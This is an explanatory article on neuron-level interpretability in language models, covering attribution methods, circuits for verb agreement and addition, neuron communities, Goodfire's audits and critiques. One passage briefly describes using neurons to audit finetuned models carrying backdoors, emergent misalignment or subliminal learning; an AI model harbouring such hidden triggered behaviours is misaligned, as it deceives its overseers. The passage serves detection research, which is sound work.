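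Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the plural phrase and 1 on the singular one, and raising its activation by a small amount raises $m$ by 0.4 times that amount. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. If there is no second phrase, researchers replace $h_i(x')$ with 0, so the score is the activation times the gradient.

Gradients describe only small changes, so they can miss redundant neurons. In the earlier example of two neurons that both detect beds, a later neuron computes $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$. When both bed neurons have an activation of 1, a small decrease in either one doesn't change the later neuron's output, so both score 0. A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. If both bed neurons rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the rise and 0 for the second half, so each neuron scores 0.5.

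Relevance patching, presented in *RelP* (2025), instead replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. It needs only one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. They also had to correct for Llama computing a neuron's activation as a product of two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives two scores of 12, which add up to 24, although the product is only 12. Halving both scores corrects the total. They used the linear steps only to compute the scores and ran the ablations on the original model.

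The last step uses the faithfulness and completeness scores defined earlier. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and is ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is ablated, and is ideally 0.

The bed neurons show why both are necessary. A circuit containing only neuron 1 still detects every bed, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. But ablating neuron 1 changes nothing, because neuron 2 also detects every bed, so the circuit's completeness is 1, the worst possible value.

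This happens in real models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced an early version of these measures, describes a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 Small for completing sentences that contain two names. The circuit's score was within 13% of the whole model's, but when the researchers disabled the main heads that output the name, other heads output it instead.

### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

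An early comparison favoured features learned by sparse autoencoders over neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Fewer than 100 of these features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

Two choices in this comparison made the neurons look worse. First, the "neurons" were coordinates of vectors such as the MLP outputs, not activations taken just after the nonlinearity. Second, the autoencoders' circuits could include error terms, each of which contains everything that an autoencoder failed to reconstruct at one place. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such a large, unexplained unit can't be compared fairly with a single neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged the model's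 performance.

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of sentence. The simplest were phrases like "The parents", and the harder ones put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. With relevance patching, that difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness.

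The main findings also held in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama when the researchers selected neurons without paired sentences. The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each token, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. The test leaves the attention heads working, so the circuit accounts only for what the MLP blocks contribute to agreement.

Knowing which circuit a neuron belongs to can help explain the neuron. One neuron in a larger circuit for subject-verb agreement had an automatically generated label about the names of scholars. On inspection, it was active at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino". The neuron's role in agreement isn't clear from the label, but it makes sense because two names joined by "and" take a plural verb.

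Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 of them with especially meaningful labels and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing the name of a capital. Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

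Changing the activation of a single neuron from the group for capitals made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. These tests are good evidence that the chosen neurons have the functions in their labels. But the researchers chose them partly for their clear labels, and more than 200 others in the circuit remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

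### Twenty-eight neurons that add

A small group of neurons can also implement a pattern that researchers first find in a whole population. Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. They first used distributed alignment search to learn subspaces of the residual stream for the two numbers being added and for the result. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, they could change either number separately just before the MLP block in layer 18 but not just after it, which suggested that the block combines the two numbers.

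They then looked for the neurons responsible. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector $d_i$ to the residual stream. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace for the result, the share of $d_i$ that lies in the subspace is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top d_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

A random vector would score about 0.06, because the subspace for addition has 16 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. The same procedure selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28.

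Feucht and colleagues tested the group by setting either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. The table gives the model's accuracy, with questions about dates and times limited to a single cycle, such as one to twelve months ahead:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left in layer 18 | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
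| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |

The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, the activation of a neuron with period 5 rises and falls, repeating every five numbers. The vectors that neurons in one group add to the stream behave like arrows in a plane. Each arrow's length depends on its neuron's activation, and the angle of the arrows' total gives the answer, as with the motor cells that together indicate the direction of an arm movement. For 18 + 4, the period-5 group points roughly two-fifths of the way around its circle, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The period-2 group indicates that the sum is even, and groups with longer periods distinguish 22 from 2, 12 and 32.

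For more than half of the neurons, the two numbers that Llama multiplies to get an activation come from different parts of the question about hours. In one neuron, the first number is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. The second is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five, such as six. Their product mixes the two nonlinearly, like the mixed cell that solved the button problem.

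No single neuron in the group gives the sum. Two of them separate odd from even, and setting only those two to zero shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the right one. The circles are therefore a population code, but one that uses only 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The group is probably not complete, since Feucht and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye. When only the 28 neurons were kept, most errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

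### Searching for groups without a task

Arora's and Feucht's groups both began with a task that people chose. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for groups in the activations alone. They put a layer's activation vectors for many tokens side by side in a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, with all but the largest weights set to zero. The matrix $Y$, which has no negative entries, gives the strength of each group at each token. Each group is a direction, but it involves only a small part of the layer. A language model rated the groups better than sparse autoencoder features at steering text towards a concept, and they were about as good at detecting concepts. Groups for different weekdays shared a core of neurons, and each also had its own neurons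 that favoured a particular day.

Groups found this way come from a single layer and reflect which neurons are active together, whether or not they affect the same prediction. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups that affect predictions and can span many layers in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and proceeded in four steps:

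1. For each prompt, score every neuron at the last token by the size of its activation times gradient, where the gradient shows how the neuron affects the probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
2. Draw a graph that connects two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than chance would predict.
3. Use an algorithm for finding communities in networks to divide the graph into groups of closely connected neurons. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
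4. Test each group by ablation on another ten million prompts.

The correction for chance in step 2 keeps neurons that are important for many prompts from being connected to every other neuron. If two neurons each appear for 1% of the ten million prompts, they should appear together about 1,000 times by chance. The researchers connected two neurons only if they appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected, or about 1,250 times in this example. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were important for more than a fifth of all prompts.

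The tests in step 4 compare the model's predictions before and after an ablation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the model was certain of the next token and an ablation reduces its probability to 50%, the divergence is 0.69. A fall to 82% gives 0.2. A group explains some set of layers on a prompt if it passes three tests:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | Required divergence |
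|---|---|---|
| The group is necessary | The group | At least 0.7 |
| The group is sufficient | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| The layers are necessary | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

Without the third test, any group would look sufficient in layers that the prediction didn't depend on.

### Six neurons after "an"

One of the communities makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the community, it is "crucial". Shilov and colleagues examined six of its neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an":

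| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers account for nearly all of these layers' contribution to the prediction. Removing the six neurons had a larger effect than removing almost everything in their layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons raise the probability of words that would be wrong after "an". Removing six random neurons made almost no difference.

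The community's function is also specific. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". But the sufficiency test leaves all the other layers and all the attention heads intact, so the six neurons don't determine the next word by themselves.

To find out how the neurons share the work, Shilov and colleagues kept each of the 64 possible subsets of the six on 100 prompts, with everything else in the six layers except the always-on neurons set to zero:

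| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| Only the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
| Only the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | About 0.2 |
| All except the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest on its own, yet removing it from the full group does almost no harm. Someone who ablated the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other groups are less redundant. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

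### How much of a group is necessary

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The answer is Scar, but a model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is, the model preferred "Simba" to "Scar". This kind of swap changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, while swapping 12 random neurons never did.

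Changing the answer rarely required the full group. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the model and question. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model initially preferred the right answer only slightly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for a similar situation, in which two different circuits both preserve a model's performance on a task. So "the circuit" for a behaviour may be one of several, and the search method can affect which one a researcher reports.

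Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how zero ablation can mislead. In a fourth model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the preference for the right capital city by 27%, and removing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons represented anything about a particular country. Setting them to zero removed a roughly constant signal that the model depended on.

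Shilov and colleagues also set neurons to zero, which can remove a constant contribution as well as one that depends on the text. This is unlikely to be a problem for the "an" community, which passes the tests almost only after "an". But about a fifth of the communities they classified seem to lower the probability of one particular token, sometimes across unrelated texts. Replacing those communities' activations with values from other prompts would show which kind of contribution they make.

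### What the groups cover

For 10.3% of the prompts in the second set, Shilov and colleagues found a community that explained the contribution of at least one layer. For 8.7% of prompts, a single community explained at least four layers, and for 3.3% it explained at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. When they limited communities to 16 neurons, they could still explain at least one layer for 6.7% of prompts.

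Some of this coverage would arise by chance. In a separate run on one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Choosing neurons by activation, without the gradient, did no better than shuffling, so how strongly a neuron responded was a poor guide to whether it belonged in a useful group.

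A language model sorted the communities from one of the six settings by function:

| Function | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing common phrases | 42% | 31% |
| Holding down a token | 20% | 20% |
| Formatting | 9% | 19% |
| Grammar | 3% | 15% |
| Completing a word | 8% | 6% |
| Favouring words from one topic | 9% | 3% |
| Recalling, copying and calculating | 4% | 3% |
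| Anything else | 5% | 3% |

Most of the explained predictions are therefore fairly routine, such as finishing a stock phrase or closing a bracket. Recalling facts and doing arithmetic account for few of them, although Feucht's neurons show that a small group can do arithmetic. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a network may benefit from having separate neurons for frequent tasks with exact answers. They did not test this, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily.

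For about nine in ten prompts, the search found no community that explained even one layer. The predictions for some of these prompts may depend on small groups of neurons that the method can't detect. It examines only the last token, so it misses neurons that act on earlier tokens. At each setting, it also assigns every neuron to a single community, although a neuron may belong to several. Other predictions may depend on thousands of neurons at once. The coverage figures can't show how many predictions are of each kind.

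## The renewed case for reading single neurons

Most neuron labels describe the inputs that activate a neuron. They leave out what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. In late 2026 two groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret when people also look at this effect. One group works at Goodfire, where Cammarata published his essay in October and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), in November. The other group, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, did their work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

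Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### One vector per neuron

In many recent language models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. One of them, the gate, goes through the nonlinearity, and the neuron's activation is the product of the result and the other sum. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of neurons in a model that handles both images and text, gives the standard formulas for a whole block. For a single neuron $i$ they become

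$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output of the block} = \sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights, and $d_i$ is the neuron's column of the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. The nonlinearity is $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to 0 when $z$ is large and negative.

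The activation $a_i$ changes from token to token but the vector $d_i$ does not, so a neuron can only add a larger or smaller multiple of $d_i$, however varied the inputs that activate it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) traces this view to Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 compared an MLP block to a memory. In this analogy, a neuron's incoming weights are a key that the block compares with the input, and its outgoing weights are the value that the block writes to the stream if the key matches.

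The multiple can be negative, because the second sum can have either sign:

| Gate sum | Other sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

When the gate is open (the first two rows), the neuron can either add a lot of $d_i$ to the stream or subtract a lot of it, usually on different inputs. Researchers therefore describe each sign separately, and Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles. A label based only on the largest positive activations would miss the cases where the neuron subtracts $d_i$.

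Some independent evidence suggests that the sign is informative. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested about 175 concepts in several models. For nearly all of them, the signs of neurons' activations separated tokens for the concept from other tokens better than a chance baseline. This result is only a correlation, and the paper did not test whether the neurons affect the output.

The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for both the Gospel and the password cracker shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds $-d_i$, which promotes "John". An automatic label based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

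### Turning a vector into words

A neuron's output vector is a list of several thousand numbers on largely arbitrary axes, so people can't read it directly. Shone and Dunlap interpret it with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates which tokens a vector makes the model more likely to produce when added to the residual stream.

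A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out the formula. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

$$J = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}, \qquad \text{score of token } w = u_w \cdot (J d_i)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the neuron's layer, $h_{\text{final}}$ is the stream at the end of the model, and $u_w$ is the vector the model uses to score token $w$. The average covers many prompts, and it includes effects on later tokens as well as on the current one.

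Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a neuron's output vector is (1, 1). The vector for "John" is (1, 0) and the vector for "river" is (0, 1), so at first the neuron seems to promote both tokens equally. But if the later layers on average double the first coordinate and halve the second, $J d_i$ is (2, 0.5), and the neuron promotes "John" four times as strongly as "river".

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes two ways to read a direction with the J-lens. One ranks all tokens by score, and the other rebuilds the direction as a sum of a few token vectors. The second helps detect neurons that combine two unrelated concepts, because rebuilding such a neuron's direction would take token vectors for both.

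Averaging can hide effects that vary with context. If a vector makes "bank" more likely in financial text and less likely by the same amount elsewhere, the average effect could be close to zero. The J-lens also describes everything in single tokens, which suits names better than, say, a neuron that tracks whether a quotation is still open.

### Cammarata's audit

Cammarata and his colleagues made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, using tools that examine both inputs and outputs. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Roughly another 7% have two related functions, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

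He contrasts these figures with the low ratings that neurons got in 2023 from Bricken and colleagues and from the GPT-4 labelling project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the labelling project scored how well a description predicted activations across passages, while the audit estimates how many jobs a pole has. The models also differ, and the audit's unit is a pole rather than a whole neuron. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and in many of those the two jobs differ.

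Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on several choices, above all on how weak an activation must be before the auditor ignores it. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that, in a million tokens, its 100 strongest activations are all on passages about the *Titanic* and the next 900 are on passages about other ships and machines. An auditor who looks at the top 0.01% of tokens finds one job, while one who looks at the top 0.1% finds that nine-tenths of the passages are about something else. Whether the neuron still has one job then depends on whether ships and steam engines count as part of it.

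He says a neuron's weaker activations are mostly for related things and seldom make it incomprehensible. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions, but it was often active just before the word "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it covered only the text before each activation.

In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has one job, since a neuron that grew by recursive generalization could respond to many things without being arbitrary. He cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many do, and he included a percentage because early readers of the essay wanted one. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate, since people decided case by case what counted as related.

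### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues put the case in a more testable form. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block contains many small networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the neurons in the other experts do nothing for that token.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6% on average. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

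Tigges and colleagues' result implies that weak activations are mostly dispensable in this model, so a label may not miss much by leaving them out. In the earlier example, the label for the legal-text neuron left out its weaker responses to recipes. However, average loss can hide damage to particular abilities, just as overall accuracy hid the importance of the bed and waterfall units. Tigges and colleagues treat the model's reasoning separately, and restore it using what they call double-negative activations.

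The result also doesn't necessarily conflict with the search for neuron communities in Llama, where picking neurons by activation alone did no better than shuffling them. That search kept only five neurons per layer, or 0.03% of them. Activation strength can be good enough for choosing the top 8% but useless for choosing the few neurons behind a particular prediction.

### Sorting activations by what they do

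For each strong activation that remains, Tigges and colleagues trace a "subcircuit" of the earlier neurons that caused it and the later neurons it affected. They then group similar subcircuits into "modes", each representing one computational function of the neuron. Most neurons have either one mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

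Modes differ from the meanings that NeuronScope counted by grouping similar descriptions. A neuron that adds "John" in texts about computing and in texts about the Bible might have two meanings by that count, but it would have one mode if the same later neurons use its output in the same way. Tigges and colleagues say that similarity between the texts is a secondary question for them, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

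Counting functions this way is reasonable for understanding how the network works. It is less helpful for someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector, because they still couldn't tell from a high activation whether the text was about the Gospel or passwords.

### Testing the new labels

AI research agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues report three main tests of the descriptions:

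| Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Predict the activation at each token | 73% of the damage from ablation recovered | The most damage that could be recovered |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in the corpus | 10 billion tokens of text |

The first result is far better than the labels of 2023 would suggest, but comparing against random text makes the test easy. A label that is too broad, like "the years 2000 and 2001", can still score well because random passages seldom contain the things it wrongly includes. If a neuron responded only to Colorado and its label was "places in America", passages about Utah and Kansas would be a stricter test.

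The second test is more demanding. Researchers ablate the neuron, which makes the network's predictions worse, and then replace its activations with those a language model predicts from the description. If the description is good, the network's predictions recover. Unlike a correlation between predicted and real activations, this test penalises errors according to how much they affect the network's predictions.

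The 73% is a share of the recoverable loss, not of the whole increase caused by ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be recovered, a score of 73% would mean the description recovered about 0.058. The score also covers only strong activations of one neuron at a time. A prediction that depends on 200 neurons would need 200 descriptions to work together, and their errors might cancel or build up.

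The third test shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron, even beyond the examples in the corpus. But the test can't reveal whether the neuron also responds to a second kind of input that the description leaves out.

### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap start from the reasons researchers gave for abandoning neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. The way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer. And facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

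They answer the first objection with the finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. Because this figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time, a neuron can respond to unrelated texts, or add one concept at its positive pole and another at its negative pole, without counting towards it. The other 99% of contributions don't necessarily have a clear meaning, because a vector that matches no token well may contain no recognisable concepts.

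To test the second objection, they moved a neuron's output vector from its own layer to a different one. If each layer represented concepts in its own way, the moved vector should have had a different effect. Instead, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which fits a stream that every block reads from and adds to. This also makes labels more useful, since researchers can directly compare the output vectors of neurons in distant layers.

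The evidence on the third objection is more mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts are indeed distributed. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A probe for athletes that combines one neuron for each sport is distributed in the same harmless sense.

"Related" is an easy standard to meet, though, because almost any neuron about places, history or government could count as related to a country's capital. In a stricter test, people would guess the fact from the neurons' labels alone, or pick out the right neurons from a list that also included neurons about similar subjects.

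### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares neurons from open models with other tools on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their strongest examples, automatic descriptions and J-lens tokens. Neither method requires training or labelled examples.

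The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is expected, since a classifier can add up many weak neurons and use others to cancel noise. Neurons are therefore most attractive when nobody has examples of the thing they want to detect. This advantage may apply in few cases, because Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with only one to ten positive examples.

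Neurons did better at steering. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more requests. Researchers normally learn the vector from examples, but a neuron's output vector is available without this step. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off.

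These two results are consistent because detection depends on what activates a neuron, which may be several unrelated things, while steering depends only on the neuron's output vector.

The post also describes using neurons to audit finetuned models, which are existing models trained further on a narrower set of data. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in these models with the same neuron in the original model. Some models had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly, or subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Finetuning tended to reuse functions that neurons already had, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

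Two versions of a model can be compared more directly through their neurons than through learned dictionaries. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit in both versions, but autoencoders trained separately on each version may divide the activations differently.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The most detailed reply to Goodfire concerns sparsity. Tigges and colleagues' figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted on the forum LessWrong by a group called inneratom-ai (2026), extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

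The share of neurons fell as models grew, in all four families of dense models. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
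| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the way the limit works. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% lets their loss rise by a smaller amount. If a small model's loss is 3 and a large model's is 2, the small model's can rise by 0.087 and the large model's by only 0.058. This makes the test somewhat stricter for large models, although it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

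Even the smallest share for a dense Gemma model is well above Goodfire's 7.8%. One reason is that Goodfire counted only neurons in the experts the router chose, keeping 320 of 4,096 in each layer. Goodfire left the model's shared expert, which is active for every token, intact. If that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the limit.

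The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only numerals to one expert, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on numerals, even if its weights are random. To check for this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in these models came from sorting the tokens. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and it warns that the result may not carry over, because routing in that model depends much less on which token is being routed.

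These results challenge the impression that a large model becomes simple once the weak activations are removed. At 286,000 neurons per token, a sentence of twenty tokens involves 5.7 million activations. A particular behaviour may need far fewer, as the circuits for verb agreement did, but researchers still have to find them. The results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job, which the study did not test. The group plans a separate labelling study.

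### Ordinary text and unusual text

Another LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), praises Goodfire's work but argues that the work's conclusions depend on the text used to reach them. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in untested situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary web pages may not help much there.

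The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). It also proposes a useful standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. A neuron labelled "Colorado" that is active on a text about Colorado doesn't meet that standard.

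The BERT experiment gives this objection some support, because the apparent meaning of a coordinate changed from one collection of text to another. Goodfire's large corpus and its tests with newly written text reduce this risk. But the new texts came from the descriptions, so they are unlikely to include kinds of input that a description missed. Shone and Dunlap's work on backdoors is closer to what the post calls for, because a backdoor is a behaviour that ordinary text does not reveal.

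### From readable neurons to behaviour

Other critics accept that many neurons may be readable but doubt that this helps much. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises several reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic expectations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

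In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues that deep causal theories eventually lead to new techniques and products, and he urges researchers to work on problems that matter instead of toy ones. By that standard, a catalogue of labelled neurons is only a start, because it isn't yet a theory of how a model plans, reasons or decides to deceive someone.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other, because someone could know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still explain almost none of a model's complex behaviour. Researchers can sometimes explain behaviour from neurons, as they did with the six neurons behind "an" and the 28 that add numbers. But both tasks are narrow and have exact answers, and no single neuron in the addition circuit gives the sum. Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far, and that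 how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.
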